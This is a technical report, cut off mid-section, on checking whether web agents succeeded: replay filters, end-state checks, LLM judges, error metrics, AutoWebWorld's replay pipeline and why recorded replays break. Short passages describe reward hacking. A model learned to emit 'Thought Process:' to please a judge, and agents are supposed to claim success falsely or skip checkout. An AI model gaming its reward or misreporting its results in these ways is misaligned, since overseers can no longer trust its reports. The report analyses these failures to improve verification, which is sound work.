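# Verifying web-agent trajectories by replay or by judges: cost, reliability and what each catches

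## What it means to verify a web agent's trajectory

A web agent is a program that uses a language model to operate websites. At each step, the model receives the current page, chooses an action such as clicking or typing, and receives the resulting page. A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a sequence of observations and actions, with the agent's stated reasoning attached to each action. Each observation contains a screenshot and a description of the page's structure.

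Verifying a trajectory means deciding whether the agent's attempt succeeded. Developers need that decision to choose which trajectories to train a new model on and to score agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that wrong verdicts corrupt both the training data and the benchmark scores.

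This report uses one invented task as its example throughout. A user tells an agent to order one blue shirt in size M. The agent opens a clothing shop, searches for shirts, picks a colour and a size, clicks "Add to cart" and checks out. The last screenshot shows a page thanking the user for the order. That page is weaker evidence of success than it looks, partly because of how a program finds a button.

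### Selectors and hidden state

A browser keeps each page in memory as a tree of elements, the Document Object Model or DOM. MDN's *Document Object Model (DOM)*, a reference page for web developers, shows the pattern: the document is the root, and headings, paragraphs and buttons branch off below it. In the shirt shop, part of the tree might look like this:

```
<ul>
  <li><h3>Blue shirt</h3>  <button>Add to cart</button></li>
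  <li><h3>White shirt</h3> <button>Add to cart</button></li>
</ul>
```

To click a button, a program needs an address for it, called a selector. If the button has an ID, the selector can be as short as `#add-to-cart`. These two buttons have no ID, and they share a label. *Locators*, a guide for the browser-control library Playwright, covers almost exactly this case. When code tries to click the button named "Add to cart", Playwright finds two matches and throws an error. The developer can narrow the selector to the list entry containing "Blue shirt", or select the first button by position.

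The guide advises against selecting elements by position, because pages change. If the shop moves the white shirt to the top of the list, the selector still finds a button, but the click adds a white shirt to the cart and no error appears.

Clicking the right button doesn't guarantee that the shop stored the right item. The cart icon changes from 0 to 1 even if the shop has stored the wrong size. *AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an "Add to cart" click. The item's identity, its quantity and any discount belong to the application's internal state, and the agent receives only a rendering of that state. In the paper's notation, an action a moves the site from state s to a new state T(s, a), and the agent observes a state s only as O(s). Two different states can produce the same observation. From here on, "hidden state" means what the application has stored,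 as opposed to what the screen shows.

Some hidden state becomes visible later in a trajectory. A checkout page normally lists colour and size, so a trajectory that passes through checkout holds better evidence than one that ends at the cart icon. But the screen can also show changes that the server has not yet saved. *useOptimistic*, a documentation page for the web-interface library React, describes a feature that displays the expected result of an action while the server is still processing it. In the page's shopping-cart example, the new item and total appear immediately, with a small mark to show that the change is pending, and the simulated server takes 0.8 seconds to respond. If saving fails, the page can return to the old cart, so a screenshot taken during that interval may show an item that the shop never saves.

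### Four questions about one order

Verifying that a run succeeded involves at least four checks: whether every step executed, whether the application reached the goal state (here, a placed order), whether that state matches the instruction, and whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for. A run can pass any of these checks and fail another.

| What the agent did | Every step executed | Order placed | Order matches the instruction | Nothing extra |
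|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a blue M in the cart and stopped | yes | no | no order | yes |
| Ordered a blue L | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ordered a blue M and a gift-wrapping service | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Clicked a button that a pop-up covered, closed the pop-up, then ordered a blue M | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ordered a blue M | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Lù and colleagues describe an agent whose user wanted to buy a box of cereal. The agent put the box in the cart but never paid, and an LLM judge accepted the trajectory.

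How far the middle two questions differ depends on the goal predicate, the condition on the state that is true exactly when the task counts as done. "An order exists" accepts the size L, while "an order exists for exactly one shirt, blue, size M" rejects both the size L and the gift wrapping. Even the stricter predicate misses changes outside the order, such as a newsletter subscription that the agent accepted on the way. Nobody can list every such extra in advance. Rosset and colleagues say the same of scoring rubrics, and their verifier makes a separate pass over the trajectory to look for side effects.

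Whether a trajectory matches the instruction is also less clear-cut than the table suggests. For example, a navy shirt may or may not count as blue. Rosset and colleagues assume that users care about their main purpose and forgive small deviations, such as a price of $5.95 rounded to $6, but not an unrequested warranty. Whoever writes a checking program has to decide before the run whether navy counts. A person or a language model can decide afterwards, but two of them may disagree.

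Verification can cover more than these four questions. Suppose the shop has sold out of blue M, and the agent searches properly and reports this. The user has no shirt, but the agent made no mistake. Rosset and colleagues therefore mark process and outcome separately, and this run would earn full marks for process and fail on outcome. Lù and colleagues ask their annotators whether the agent kept repeating actions without making progress. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes a system for training computer-use agents, keeps a trajectory only if it passes three verifiers, which check correctness, efficiency and whether the agent consulted the user before critical steps. An agent that invents a phone number for the delivery form could pass the first two. On live websites, *Fara-1.5* treats a trajectory as correct if its process score is at least 0.8, so an honest report that the shirt is sold out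 can count as correct, whereas a benchmark that counts completed orders would mark it as a failure.

### What each kind of verifier has to go on

Verifiers come in four kinds, and they differ first of all in the evidence available to them.

A replay filter re-executes a trajectory's actions on the site and discards the trajectory if any step fails. Wu and colleagues filter their data this way. The filter checks only whether each selector matched an element and each action went through, so a trajectory that orders a size L shirt passes if every click works, whatever size the instruction asked for. Replay also needs a site that the developer can reset, because replaying the order on a live shop would buy a second shirt.

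An end-state check tests the stored state or the output after the run against a written condition. With access to the shop's database, it can read the colour and size directly, whereas a screenshot may not show them. Normally only whoever runs the site has that access, and somebody has to write the condition for each task. Many checks called end-state checks examine less than the database. Lù and colleagues list the methods in two common benchmarks, WebArena and VisualWebArena: matching the agent's answer against a string, running a program over the page's HTML, querying an image on the page, and comparing the final web address, which can end in "order-confirmed" without including the shirt's size.

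An LLM judge is a language model, often one that reads images, that receives the instruction and part of the record. Judges vary widely in which part they receive. In the comparison by Rosset and colleagues, the judge from the WebVoyager benchmark gets the screenshots and the agent's final answer but no list of actions. WebJudge gets every action and a selection of screenshots, but no final answer. If the only screenshot showing the shirt size isn't selected, WebJudge has to decide without it.

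Human annotators usually work from the same record. The six experts who labelled trajectories for Lù and colleagues used an interface that displayed screenshots, actions and reasoning, and they could also open the website when the screenshots were inconclusive. A person or model that decides from the record alone, without access to the environment, is an external judge and can establish only what the record supports. *VeriCUA* (2026), a verifier that normally gathers its own evidence, abstains on recorded trajectories when the recording holds no evidence for a requirement, while most judges have to answer yes or no even then.

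### Measuring a verifier's mistakes

Suppose an agent attempts the shirt task 100 times and succeeds in 40. A verifier judges each attempt, and someone who knows the true outcomes sorts the verdicts. The counts are invented, but Rosset and colleagues measured judges both better and worse than this one.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| Verifier rejects | 4 | 42 | 46 |
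| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The false rejection rate is the share of successful trajectories that the verifier rejects, 4 of 40, or 10%. Papers often call it the false negative rate, or give its complement, recall, which is 90% here. The false acceptance rate, which papers call the false positive rate, is the share of failed trajectories that the verifier accepts, 18 of 60, or 30%. Precision is the share of accepted trajectories that succeeded, 36 of 54, or 67%.

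Precision depends on the agent as well as on the verifier. If a weaker agent succeeds in only 10 of 100 runs, the same verifier accepts 9 good runs and 27 bad ones. Its precision drops to 25%, even though its error rates are unchanged. Precision measured on one agent is therefore a poor estimate of precision on another.

The plain rate of agreement between verifier and truth is 78% in the table, since 36 plus 42 verdicts are right. This number flatters lazy verifiers. If 90 of 100 runs fail, a program that rejects everything agrees with the truth 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the formula as

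κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept its own overall rate of saying yes. In the table the verifier says yes to 54% and the truth to 40%, so chance agreement is 0.54 × 0.40 + 0.46 × 0.60, or about 0.49. Kappa is then (0.78 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), about 0.57. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, which is what the program that rejects everything scores. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest thinking in disagreements instead: at 0.57, the two disagree a little under half as often as chance would produce.

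Kappa treats the verifier and the truth as two equal raters, and it does not show which kind of error is more common. A developer needs the rate of each kind of error to see this, because the two have different consequences.

### Why training and scoring suffer differently

The simplest way to train on trajectories is to keep the accepted ones and have a model imitate them. A false rejection then loses one good example and the money spent collecting it, while a false acceptance puts a wrong example in the training set. With the verifier above, a third of the shirt orders that the model learns from (18 of 54) are failures. Lù and colleagues rank judges by precision for this reason and treat recall as a matter of sample efficiency. However, false rejections do little harm only if they are roughly random. A verifier that rejects every run with a pop-up, for example, leaves the model with no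 examples of how to close one.

In reinforcement learning the verdict is the reward, and the preference for precision is harder to establish. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifier errors and conclude that the kind of mistake a verifier makes matters more than how often it makes one. The usual effect of random mistakes is slower learning. In one code-generation study they cover, the model scored 20.8 with a clean verifier. At an equal overall level of noise, it scored 16.0 when false rejections dominated and 14.6 when false acceptances did. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which also trained on programming tasks, swapped the two rates and got mixed results. With 50% false rejections and 5% false acceptances, the peak reward was 0.896, against 0.878 with the rates swapped. With 50% false rejections and 15% false acceptances, it was 0.860,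 against 0.886 with the rates swapped. Nearly every setting was run only once, and the paper draws no general preference from the results.

False acceptances do more harm when the model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi report that an LLM judge tended to approve answers that opened like a piece of reasoning, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs had become the words "Thought Process:". In the shirt example, the equivalent would be a judge that accepts any run ending in "I have placed your order". An agent trained against that judge would be rewarded for writing the sentence even if it skipped the checkout. False rejections offer no such shortcut, which is the better reason to worry most about false acceptances when the verdicts are used for training.

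A benchmark score suffers from both errors, and they pull in opposite directions. The verifier in the table reports a success rate of 54% for an agent whose true rate is 40%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the general relation, which in the terms used here is

reported rate = true rate × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − true rate) × false acceptance rate

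Lee and colleagues use the same 10% and 30% error rates as their example. When an agent's true success rate is below 75%, the verifier inflates the score because there are many failures for it to accept by mistake. Above 75%, it deflates the score, so an agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time scores 84%. At 75%, the errors cancel and the score is correct, even though 15 of every 100 verdicts are wrong.

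The true success rate can be recovered from the reported rate by subtracting the false acceptance rate and dividing by one minus the sum of the two error rates, which turns 54% back into 40%. Lee and colleagues estimate the error rates from a sample that humans have also labelled. The correction holds only if those rates apply to the agent under test, and this matters most for rankings. If a second agent has a true rate of 50%, its reported rate with the same verifier is 60%, so the two agents are still ranked correctly, though the gap shrinks from ten points to six. But if the weaker agent ends every run with a confident claim of success, and the judge therefore accepts 45% of its failures instead of 30%, its reported rate rises to 63%, above the better agent's 60%.

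## AutoWebWorld: replaying every trajectory and discarding any that fails a step

Correcting a benchmark score requires the verifier's error rates, and measuring those requires knowing which runs really succeeded. This is hard to know on a live website because the application's state is hidden. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by making their own websites. Their pipeline, AutoWebWorld, generates each site from a written set of rules. A search program finds paths that reach a goal under those rules, and the replay filter then tests every path in a browser. A language model writes an instruction to match each path after the search has found it, and no agent attempts a task at any point.

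### The rules of a site

A finite state machine (FSM) lists a system's states, the actions allowed in each state, and the state each action leads to. In AutoWebWorld, a state s is a pair (p, σ), where p is the page and σ is its signature, a set of named variables with their current values, such as the search text, the active filters or the contents of the cart. On the shirt shop's product page, the signature might be {colour: blue, size: none}. Choosing size M changes it to {colour: blue, size: M}, which is a new state even though the page is the same. The signature should hold only variables that affect success or later choices, since each extra variable multiplies the number of states.

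Every action has preconditions and effects. Preconditions are tests on the signature. "Add to cart", for example, might require that the size is not "none". If a precondition fails, the simplest rule is that nothing happens, so T(s, a) = s. If all of them hold, the effects change the variables they name and leave the rest alone. For an action that stays on the page, the next state is

T(s, a) = (p, Apply(σ, eff(s, a)))

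For an action that leads to another page p′, it is

T(s, a) = (p′, Init(p′) ⊕ Carry(σ′))

where σ′ is the signature after the effects, Init(p′) supplies the new page's default values, and Carry(σ′) supplies the values that survive the move, such as the chosen size. The symbol ⊕ stands for a fixed rule that merges the two. Only simple effects are legal, such as setting a value, counting up or down, or adding an item to a set. Each action in a given state therefore has exactly one outcome, and a program can compute it without opening a browser.

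Three agents, all running on GPT-5.1, produce these rules. One proposes an FSM from a theme and the name of a real website, a second validates it, and a third revises it until it passes. The validator checks that the start page leads to every success page, that preconditions refer only to signature variables, and that every effect and page change is well defined. It also checks that searching, filtering or sorting resets the page number, since someone on page 4 might otherwise stay there when the new results fill only two pages. These checks test consistency, but Wu and colleagues also want the page transitions to resemble those of real websites, which the validator has to judge. If it accepts a shop that lets people check out without an address, the mistake carries over into every later stage.

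Coding agents running on Gemini 3 Pro then turn the FSM into a website built with Vue, a JavaScript framework for web interfaces. They first produce a style guide, a to-do list, mock data and an executable version of the FSM. Next they write the pages in batches, reviewing their work after each batch. Finally they build the project, and if the build fails, they use the error messages to repair it. A button that compiles but does the wrong thing doesn't trigger this repair, because the build still succeeds.

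The FSM assigns a unique selector to every element that a user can operate, and the coding agents must put the same selectors into the pages. If they do, this prevents the problem with the two identical "Add to cart" buttons in the shirt shop.

### Finding the paths

AutoWebWorld finds its trajectories by breadth-first search, which visits all states one action away from the start, then all states two actions away, and so on. The search skips any combination of page and signature it has already visited and stops at a maximum depth. It tests each state against a goal predicate G(s). The simplest predicate is true when the page is on the list of success pages. A stricter one can also require particular values, such as a certain item in the cart.

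The search moves outwards one action at a time, so the first path it finds to a goal state is a shortest one, counted in FSM actions. Training on such paths gives an agent examples of very direct behaviour, but none of noticing a mistake, such as picking the wrong size, and going back.

Wu and colleagues print one complete path, from a site modelled on Airtable, a service for building shared databases called "bases". The path sets up an automation that sends an email whenever someone creates a record. It has 11 FSM actions, each with its own short procedure of browser operations, for a total of 14 clicks and one hover. The first seven actions accept cookies, open the list of bases, allow access to the user's location, sort the list, open a base, go to its automations page and open the form for a new automation. The last four fill in the form.

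| FSM action | Effect in the FSM | Operations in the browser |
|---|---|---|
| Select trigger | trigger = record created | click `#trigger-dropdown`, click `#trigger-record-created` |
| Next | form moves on to the choice of action | click `#next-to-action` |
| Select action | action = send email | click `#action-dropdown`, click `#action-send-email` |
| Save | automation saved | click `#save-automation-button` |

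The printed example contains only the action names and the operations. The effects in the middle column are the ones the names imply.

Playwright then performs all 15 operations on the generated site. For each one, it uses the selector to find the element's bounding box, then acts on the element, for instance by clicking its centre. The pipeline also collects screenshots. If a selector matches nothing, the filter discards the whole trajectory, even if this happens on the last operation. A surviving trajectory pairs its browser actions with the sequence of FSM states, which a recording from a live website could not include.

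### What the FSM certifies and what replay certifies

Let s₀, s₁, …, sₙ be the states that the FSM computes along a path, and let ŝ₀, ŝ₁, …, ŝₙ be the states that the generated site goes through when Playwright replays that path. The search returns only paths that end in a goal state, which guarantees that G(sₙ) is true. Replay shows that each element existed on the site when its step was replayed. A developer wants to know whether the site itself ended in the goal state, meaning that G(ŝₙ) is true. That follows only if ŝₙ and sₙ agree on every variable in G.

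It is unclear whether the filter tests this agreement, because Wu and colleagues describe the filter in two ways. In their section on filtering, a trajectory passes if all its steps execute, but the caption to their pipeline diagram also requires it to reach "the intended goal state". This added condition would make the test much stronger, since checking it would require reading the site's state, or at least recognising its success page.

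The appendix supports the weaker reading. It describes a final check, run entirely inside the FSM, that goes through the path again, confirms each precondition, applies each effect and evaluates G on the last state. A path the search has just found will therefore pass whatever the website does. The appendix also calls the FSM's transition "the source of truth for correctness" and treats the browser operations as one way of carrying it out. In the ICML 2026 abstract, Wu and colleagues likewise write that reaching a goal state "in the FSM graph" confirms success. Xu (2026), in *(ICML 2026) AutoWebWorld*, a company blog post about the paper, repeats the stronger version but doesn't explain how the filter would recognise the goal state in the browser. On the published description, the goal check runs on the FSM and the browser check covers the steps, but only the filter's code could confirm this.

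### How a button with the wrong effect survives

Suppose a coding agent wrote the code for the option "when a record is updated", copied it for "when a record is created", and did not change the stored value. When Playwright clicks `#trigger-record-created`, the site stores "record updated". The Next button is there whichever trigger is stored, so the replay continues, and the filter accepts the trajectory four operations later. The trajectory's FSM states contain "record created", but the automation on the site sends emails when a record is updated.

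Replay could catch a different bug in the same place. If the click stored nothing, and the site displayed the Next button only after the user had chosen a trigger, the replay would stop at `#next-to-action`. Replay catches a wrong effect when a later step needs an element that the wrong state doesn't display. It therefore catches more when each page depends closely on the ones before it, and it catches least at the end of the path. No selector follows the click on Save, so the replay would complete all 15 operations even if that button did nothing. The same would be true of "Place order" in the shirt shop, the click that is supposed to complete the purchase.

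Replay could also miss a misdirected click if the code clicks at the centre of a button's rectangle. The click goes to whatever is on top at that point, so a pop-up could receive it without causing an error, unless the code first checks that the button is uncovered.

No one has published a count of such errors in AutoWebWorld's sites. Studies of other generated sites suggest that similar errors are common before anyone looks for them. The pilot study in *WebHarbor* (2026), a later project that has people inspect the generated sites, found broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that didn't respond, on 14 of 26 websites. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, found an average of 12.4 defects per site in 500 raw generated sites. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible, and automatic checks and repairs raised this to 94.8%.

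Many of those defects would not threaten AutoWebWorld's data, because a dead link or missing control breaks the replay and the trajectory is discarded. The FSM should also prevent some errors by giving the coding agents explicit rules. The dangerous defects are the ones that leave every button in place. *WebRISE* (2026) lists several that an earlier benchmark's checks had missed. On one site, editing a saved link works but silently corrupts the addresses of other saved links. On another, a prize wheel appears to work on every spin, but the list of winnings keeps only the latest prize. A replay that edits one link or spins the wheel three times would still pass.

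In *DashArena*, Wang and Deng (2026) tested how well a successful replay indicates the quality of a generated page. Language models built interactive data dashboards and wrote a walkthrough for each, which a browser replayed. Human annotators compared the dashboards in pairs. Rules based only on execution agreed with the annotators' majority on 42.4% of the pairs, while a judge model that also received the task and the screenshots agreed on 79.8%. In about nine out of ten pairs, both walkthroughs replayed without an error, so success or failure alone could rarely distinguish the two dashboards. The annotators were choosing the better dashboard overall, so these figures don't measure how often an action had the wrong effect.

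In *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) class AutoWebWorld's method as replay against a state machine. Their own six mock sites instead log each significant event and its details, such as the item and quantity when something is added to the basket. A task passes if the log contains the required events with the required values. On the automation site, such a condition could require a saved automation with the trigger "record created", and the faulty button would make the task fail. In *WebForge* (2026), some generated sites compute a code from everything the agent has done so far, which the agent must report. A wrong state should then produce a wrong code.

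AutoWebWorld could probably add an end-state check with little work. Its sites run in the browser, and the one data file that Wu and colleagues print keeps its contents in the browser's session storage, where a script can read them. After the last click, the replay filter could compare the stored values with the expected final state, which is already in the record. This would work only if the generated pages store their variables in a form that can be matched to the FSM's variables.

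### What replay never tests

DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model, writes the instructions from the complete path after the filter has finished. Because each task is written after its trajectory, the pipeline wastes nothing on failed attempts at the task. This also means the replay has no instruction to check the trajectory against. The pipeline diagram has a box labelled "Match user intent?", but the description of the filter doesn't mention such a test.

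In the automation example, the instruction could fail to match the path. The path selects "send email" but never enters a recipient or a message. If DeepSeek writes "Email the sales team whenever someone adds a record", the trajectory passes every check even though it doesn't do what the instruction asks. An instruction can also leave out too much. The path sorts the list of bases by date, and if the instruction doesn't mention sorting or name the base, an agent trained on the trajectory learns to sort for no apparent reason.

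The path also includes a click on the button that lets the site use the visitor's location. A person who wants an email automation hasn't asked to share their location, so a strict reviewer might reject the trajectory. A shortest path leaves out most unrequested actions because it includes only what is needed to reach the goal, but it still has to include any that the FSM requires.

How often the instructions are wrong is unknown. Wu and colleagues limit the risk by building them from templates, which leave the writer fewer details to invent. There are five ways of finding or narrowing down an item (search, scroll, slider, sort and checkbox). One family of instructions names the item, another describes what it looks like, and a third consists of questions about a screenshot, such as what a doctor's rating is on a health site. The pipeline is meant to do without external judges, but it uses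 one for the third family only, where the FSM cannot help. A vision-language model checks that the answer is visible in the screenshot.

*AgentHER* (2026) describes a check that AutoWebWorld lacks. Like AutoWebWorld, it writes instructions for existing trajectories, but it uses failed ones that happen to accomplish something else. A second model then compares each new instruction with its trajectory and is told to reject the instruction unless the trajectory supports every claim. In AutoWebWorld, such a check would catch the invented sales team. It would also reintroduce an LLM judge with its own error rates, though the judge's task would be easier than usual because the FSM states would show what each step was supposed to change.

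A language model also adds the reasoning for each step afterwards, because the search algorithm doesn't produce reasons that a person would recognise. Replay doesn't test this reasoning either. If the faulty trigger button leaves "when a record is updated" on the screen, the recorded next action is still to click Next, and the model has to justify that click.

Errors of this kind would also affect the sites' second use, as a benchmark. Wu and colleagues gave two agents 25 tasks from their clones of Quora and GitHub. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model for operating screens, completed 20% and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 16%, a difference of only one task. Both agents scored lower than on live websites, and Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the generated sites are not too easy. They may be right, but unclear instructions and faulty buttons would also lower the scores.

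### The yield

The pipeline produced 29 websites and 11,663 trajectories that passed the filter, at a reported $0.04 per trajectory. The trajectories average 21.94 steps. Clones of five sites (GitHub, Skyscanner, Headspace, Slack and Walmart) supply just over half of them, and the Microsoft Teams clone supplies 35 trajectories.

Wu and colleagues don't report how many trajectories the filter rejected. They write only that "a small fraction" of the candidates may fail, without giving a percentage or the number of candidates, and Xu gives no figure either. The low yield of the Teams clone is therefore hard to interpret. Its FSM may have few paths to a goal, or the search may have found hundreds of paths and the site may have broken on most of them. With about 22 steps in a path, even a small failure rate per step could lead to many rejections. If the site did break on most paths, the remaining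 trajectories would probably contain more of the errors that replay misses, because the coding agents that wrote the broken buttons also wrote the ones that work but do the wrong thing.

Wu and colleagues left most of the accepted trajectories out of the training set. Many were near-duplicates that solved the same task by similar routes, so the researchers kept one from each group. The remaining 1,215 trajectories have 12,585 steps, or about 10 each, roughly half the average for the full collection. The researchers also turned individual steps into exercises in locating an element on a screenshot, which they call grounding examples. These make up about a fifth of the 16,253 samples in the final training set.

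### The training results

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each recorded step, the model produces eight attempts. Each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. The reward is a sum of three parts, each worth at most one point:

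R = R_act + R_coord + R_fmt

A model earns the first point for choosing the same type of action as the record, such as a click, the second for clicking or hovering inside the recorded element's rectangle, and the third for using the correct output format. For actions other than clicking and hovering, a model that chooses the right type gets the second point automatically. A model that types "red shirt" where the record has "blue shirt" can therefore earn all three points.

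The model thus copies recorded steps one at a time, and nobody checks whether it could finish a task. This changes how much harm a bad trajectory does. In the automation with the faulty trigger, clicking "when a record is created" still follows the instruction, so rewarding it is correct. The harm comes in the following steps, where the screen may show the wrong trigger and the model is still rewarded for continuing. A mistaken instruction is worse because it can make the rewarded click itself wrong.

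The main test was WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. The researchers dropped six of its 15 sites because of access blocks and CAPTCHAs. With a limit of 15 actions per task, training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 5.62% to 27.42%. The 3-billion-parameter model rose from 3.96% to 15.09%. These percentages are consistent with a total of 353 tasks, of which the larger model would have solved 18 before training and 97 afterwards. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best of the other open models tested, scored 26.51%, or 94 tasks, three fewer than the trained 7-billion-parameter model.

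These scores come from a test on real websites, where no FSM exists, so an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, decided from the instruction and the record whether each run had succeeded. Wu and colleagues report no error rates for the judge, but the untrained model's score limits how lenient it can have been. The judge accepted only 5.62% of that model's runs, so if nearly all of them really failed, it accepted at most about 6% of the failures. At the same rate, false acceptances would explain fewer than five of the trained model's 27 points. Training may have raised the rate by making failed runs look more convincing, but the rate would have to be several times higher to account for the whole improvement.

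So the training data very probably helped, but no published experiment isolates the effect of the replay filter. Wu and colleagues report only one ablation (an experiment that removes a component to measure its contribution), and it removes the grounding examples. Without them, the smaller model learned to click in the right place more slowly and levelled off at a lower reward.

AutoWebWorld's scaling experiment suggests that much of the gain from training needed little data. The larger model scored 3.92% with 8 training samples, 17.59% with 256, 19.09% with 1,024 and 27.42% with all 16,253, so more than half of the improvement came within the first 256 samples. A few hundred steps can hardly teach a model how dozens of websites work, but they can teach it the required action format and how to give click coordinates. It would probably learn those from slightly faulty trajectories too. The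 scores of larger models also fit this explanation. Gemini 3 Pro scored only 5.46% in this set-up, which is hard to explain by a lack of general ability.

The directness of the paths is another possible explanation. *MolmoWeb* (2026), which presents an open web agent that scored 68.5% on WebVoyager under different test conditions, compares human and synthetic trajectories for the same instructions and finds that the model trained on the synthetic ones did better. One suggested reason is that people explore and take detours, which makes their recordings harder to imitate. AutoWebWorld's shortest paths have no detours, whether or not they are filtered.

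Measuring the filter's contribution would require training one model on accepted trajectories and another on an equal number of unfiltered candidates, with the broken ones cut off where the replay stopped. A third model could train on accepted trajectories that also passed a check of the site's final state. If the third did no better than the first, buttons that have the wrong effect would matter little for this kind of training, even if they matter for scoring.

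## Broken selectors and changed pages: how replay rejects valid trajectories

Suppose the shirt shop's "Add to cart" button has the selector `#add-to-cart`, and a trajectory that uses it places the correct order. A week later, the site's developer changes the selector to `#cart-add`. The button still works for shoppers, but the next replay can't find the old selector, so the filter discards a successful trajectory. Shared selectors protect AutoWebWorld from this as long as the coding agents copy them correctly, but developers who replay trajectories on someone else's site don't have that protection.

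### Why valid trajectories fail on replay

Software testers know this problem well because they record browser sessions and replay them on each new version of a program. In *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, Hammoudi (2016) followed such recordings through 453 versions of eight web applications, repairing them whenever they broke, and classified the causes of 1,065 breakages.

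| Cause | Example in the shirt shop | Share of breakages |
|---|---|---|
| The selector no longer finds its element | The button's ID changes | 73.6% |
| The site needs different input | Size M has gone from the menu, or a phone number is now compulsory | 15.2% |
| A pop-up appears or disappears | A newsletter offer covers the button | 5.0% |
| The page reloads at a different moment | Choosing a colour now reloads the page | 3.6% |
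| The session lasts longer or shorter | The shop logs the user out during checkout | 2.6% |

Many of the selector breakages came from trivial edits, such as changing `submitbutton` to `SubmitButton`. Replay also rejects valid trajectories whose dates have passed. A trajectory that books delivery for 3 March replays only until 3 March, though it succeeded when the agent recorded it and may still be a good training example.

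Timing can break a replay even when the site hasn't changed. *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation* (2022) gives two main reasons why a program fails to find an element: the page's structure has changed, or the element isn't on the screen at that moment. *Who's to Blame?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a case on the travel site Agoda. A script picks the first child's age from a menu, opens the second child's menu and looks for "7 years old". The first menu is still briefly in the page, so the script finds the option there. That menu disappears before the script clicks, so the click fails.

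Strict replay also tends to discard trajectories in which the agent recovers from a mistake. If a pop-up blocked one of the agent's clicks, the replay stops at that click, even if the agent then closed the pop-up and finished the order.

### What Playwright waits for

A replay tool can avoid some timing failures by waiting. According to Playwright's *Auto-waiting*, a documentation page, the library runs five checks before it clicks an element:

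- The selector matches exactly one element.
- The element is visible, meaning that it takes up space and the page's styling does not hide it.
- It has stopped moving, meaning that its position and size stay the same for two consecutive animation frames.
- It would receive the click, meaning that nothing covers it at that point.
- It is enabled.

If the element doesn't pass in time, the action fails with a timeout error. Typing into a field only requires the field to be visible, enabled and editable, so it may be moving or covered. Pressing a key requires none of these checks. A developer can also force a click, which skips the non-essential checks, including the one for covering elements.

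These checks help when a page is slow. In Playwright's example, a "Sign Up" button stays disabled while the server checks whether a username is free, and Playwright waits to click until the button is enabled. If a pop-up stays open, the replay still fails, but it stops with an error instead of clicking the pop-up by mistake. The checks cover only the element itself, so if the shop enables "Add to cart" before it has stored the chosen size, Playwright clicks too early and reports no problem.

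### How often recordings break

Zhang and colleagues measured how long recordings keep working on live websites. They started with Mind2Web, a dataset of tasks that people had carried out on 137 popular sites by mid-2023. They excluded 17 sites that had closed or blocked automated visitors, and turned the longest recorded task from each of the remaining 120 into a script for Selenium, an older browser-control tool. All 120 scripts failed in late 2024. The researchers repaired each script until it passed at least twice, but about six months later 98 of them (81.7%) had failed again.

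The dataset's creators had verified the action sequences, so a replay filter would have rejected 120 good recordings out of 120. The sample overstates the usual rejection rate because long tasks break more easily than short ones. Poorly chosen selectors were the most common problem in the first round, contributing to 99 failures. Outdated dates and other test data contributed to 42, changed workflows to 30 and pop-ups from the site itself to 8. Many scripts failed for several reasons.

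Kluge and Stocco (2025), in *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications*, tracked individual links, buttons and other elements on 30 popular homepages, comparing versions four months apart. In 2,012 of 10,376 comparisons (19%), the element's ID and two addresses based on its place in the page had all stopped working. Homepages change often, so selectors for a checkout form may last longer.

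A replay can fail on an outdated selector even though the site still has the function. In *ReproBreak*, Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues (2026) examined 580 selector changes in four open-source projects. They first confirmed that the test passed with the new selector, then put the old one back. The test failed in 449 cases, although the function it tested still worked. In the other 131, the old selector still worked, so counting selector edits in a project's history overstates breakage.

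### How small failure rates add up

All of these studies concern ageing. A replay shortly after recording should fail far less often, but even a low rate per step matters, because the filter discards a trajectory if any step fails. Let e be the probability that one step of a valid trajectory fails on replay, and T the number of steps. If steps fail independently, all T steps succeed with probability (1 − e)^T, so the filter rejects the trajectory with probability

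1 − (1 − e)^T

Mind2Web's trajectories average about 7 steps and AutoWebWorld's about 22. The table adds a longer task of 50 steps.

| Failure rate per step | 7 steps | 22 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 7% | 20% | 39% |
| 5% | 30% | 68% | 92% |

To keep 95% of valid 22-step trajectories, a developer needs a failure rate of about 0.23% per step, or one in 430. On live sites, steps fail far more often than this after a few months. The scripts that Zhang and colleagues tested average just under 20 lines, so they can hardly average more than 20 steps. Only 18% of them still worked after half a year, which, by the formula, implies a failure rate of at least 8% per step.

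### Which trajectories disappear

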